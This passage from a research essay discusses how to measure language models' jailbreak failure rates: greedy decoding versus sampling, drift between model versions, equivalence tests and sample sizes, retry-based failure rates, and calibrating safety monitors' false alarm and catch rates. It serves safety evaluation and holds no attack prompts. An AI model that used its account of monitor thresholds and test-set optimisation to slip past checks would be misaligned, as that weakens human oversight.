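According to Beyer and colleagues, most jailbreak research in 2025 used greedy decoding. They argue that this makes models look safer than they are, and recommend drawing several replies per prompt under realistic settings. They also acknowledge the counterargument that some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so tests that need little computation let researchers with limited computing power try out ideas. Even a small test can reveal a large effect, and other areas of machine learning have advanced despite flawed benchmarks. Greedy replies are also easy to reproduce, apart from rounding effects, and Reisizadeh and colleagues found that unlearning methods mostly keep the same ranking under greedy decoding and sampling.

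Limited compute is a reason to generate only one reply per prompt, but that reply doesn't have to be greedy. Sampling one reply takes about as much computation. For a given failure rate P and n randomly chosen prompts, the standard error of the estimated average failure rate is √(P(1 − P)/n) with either method, which is 0.44 percentage points for a rate of 2% and 1,000 prompts. The developer in the example could therefore have estimated the deployed model's average failure rate directly by sampling once per prompt at T = 1. Saving the replies would let other people check the labels, though a new run would produce different text.

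Greedy decoding has a real advantage in detecting whether an update has changed anything. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures drift between versions t and t + 1 of a system as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as an answer or a refusal. Under greedy decoding, two identical versions have a drift of almost zero. Under sampling, a prompt that the model refuses 90% of the time gets different outcomes in 18% of pairs even if nothing has changed. An evaluator who samples therefore has to run the old version twice to find out how much disagreement is normal. *RADE* adds that drift can be an improvement, and that the statistic misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same.

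Greedy tests work well for spotting changes between versions and for early comparisons of methods, but they are a poor basis for claims about how often a sampled deployment fails, especially when users can retry. Even the ranking of models can reverse, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B when Angell and colleagues increased the number of samples.

### Running a matched test

Instead of defending each premise, an evaluator can run the same prompts under the tested settings and the deployed ones, and compare the results.

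1. **Record the whole system.** The record should include the model version or hash, system prompt, filters, number format, reasoning effort and full decoding rule. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) presents a tool called SimpleAudit that treats the scenarios, judge, tested model and sampling configuration as parts of one measuring instrument.
2. **Choose the measure and the margin before seeing any results.** The margin is the largest difference that the operator would accept.
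3. **Alternate between the two settings.** If the provider changes the model during the test, the change will then affect both sets of replies about equally.
4. **Check the judge on both sets.** Beyer and colleagues suggest labelling about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence, because automated judges can make different errors on different kinds of text. The same check makes sense for a new decoding rule.

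**The number of prompts.** Suppose the developer in the example will accept a difference of at most one percentage point between greedy decoding and T = 1. With 10,000 harmful requests a day, that would allow up to 100 extra harmful replies. The test passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within one point of zero in both directions, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing at about 5%. If the true rates are equal, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

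n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · ψ / δ²

Here δ is the margin and ψ is the share of prompts whose two replies get different labels. If ψ is 3%, the developer needs 8.56 × 0.03 / 0.01² ≈ 2,570 prompts, each with one reply under each setting. If the two settings used different prompts, each setting would need about 3,360. If the developer cares only about an increase in failures, a one-sided test needs about 1,860 prompts, each answered under both settings.

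Beyer and colleagues note that most jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts. Under the same assumptions, 500 prompts give a margin of about 2.3 points and 100 prompts give a margin of about 5 points, which is more than twice the failure rate in the example. Drawing more samples per prompt reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't make a small set of prompts more representative.

Two decoding settings can show no significant difference in failure rate and still not pass an equivalence test. Suppose that out of 2,600 prompts, 45 fail only at T = 1 and 33 fail only under greedy decoding. The failure rates differ by 0.46 percentage points, which an ordinary test would not find significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 1.02 points, so it narrowly misses a one-point equivalence margin.

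Two settings can pass this test and still differ in how often repeated attempts produce a rare failure. The evaluator therefore also needs to draw many samples for at least some prompts at the deployed settings and report the share of prompts with at least one failure in k attempts. A sensible k is the number of times a determined user could retry. Because the judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the flagged replies by hand.

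If the deployment selects among several answers, the evaluator should test the selected ones. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) makes this point about researchers who use a model's predictions instead of experiments to choose among candidate designs. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% when choosing from 100 candidates, an audit of individual predictions would have to find an error rate below one in 10,000. One cautious model would have failed this audit because it made errors on 4.8% of individual candidates, although the designs it selected never failed. Auditing the selected designs gave the right verdict in every case. About 300 rounds of selection without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%. The same calculation applies to best-of-n, as long as the test prompts are a random sample of those the deployment will receive.

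After any change in decoding settings, the operator needs new harmless replies to reset the monitor's threshold to the intended false alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 harmless replies exceed the threshold, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. If 1% of 10,000 replies exceed it, the range narrows to about 0.8–1.2%. Measuring how many failures the monitor catches takes more work because failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, collecting 100 harmful replies takes about 5,000 prompts. If the monitor catches 90 of those 100, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

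*RADE* recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers could optimise for a known set while their models change in other ways. They propose that providers re-evaluate a system when its refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, and disclose changes to components such as system prompts, classifiers, routing and inference-compute budgets. Their list doesn't include temperature or truncation, so a provider could change either without disclosing it unless the change in behaviour was large enough to be noticed. Outsiders may not be allowed to test for such changes, because six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.
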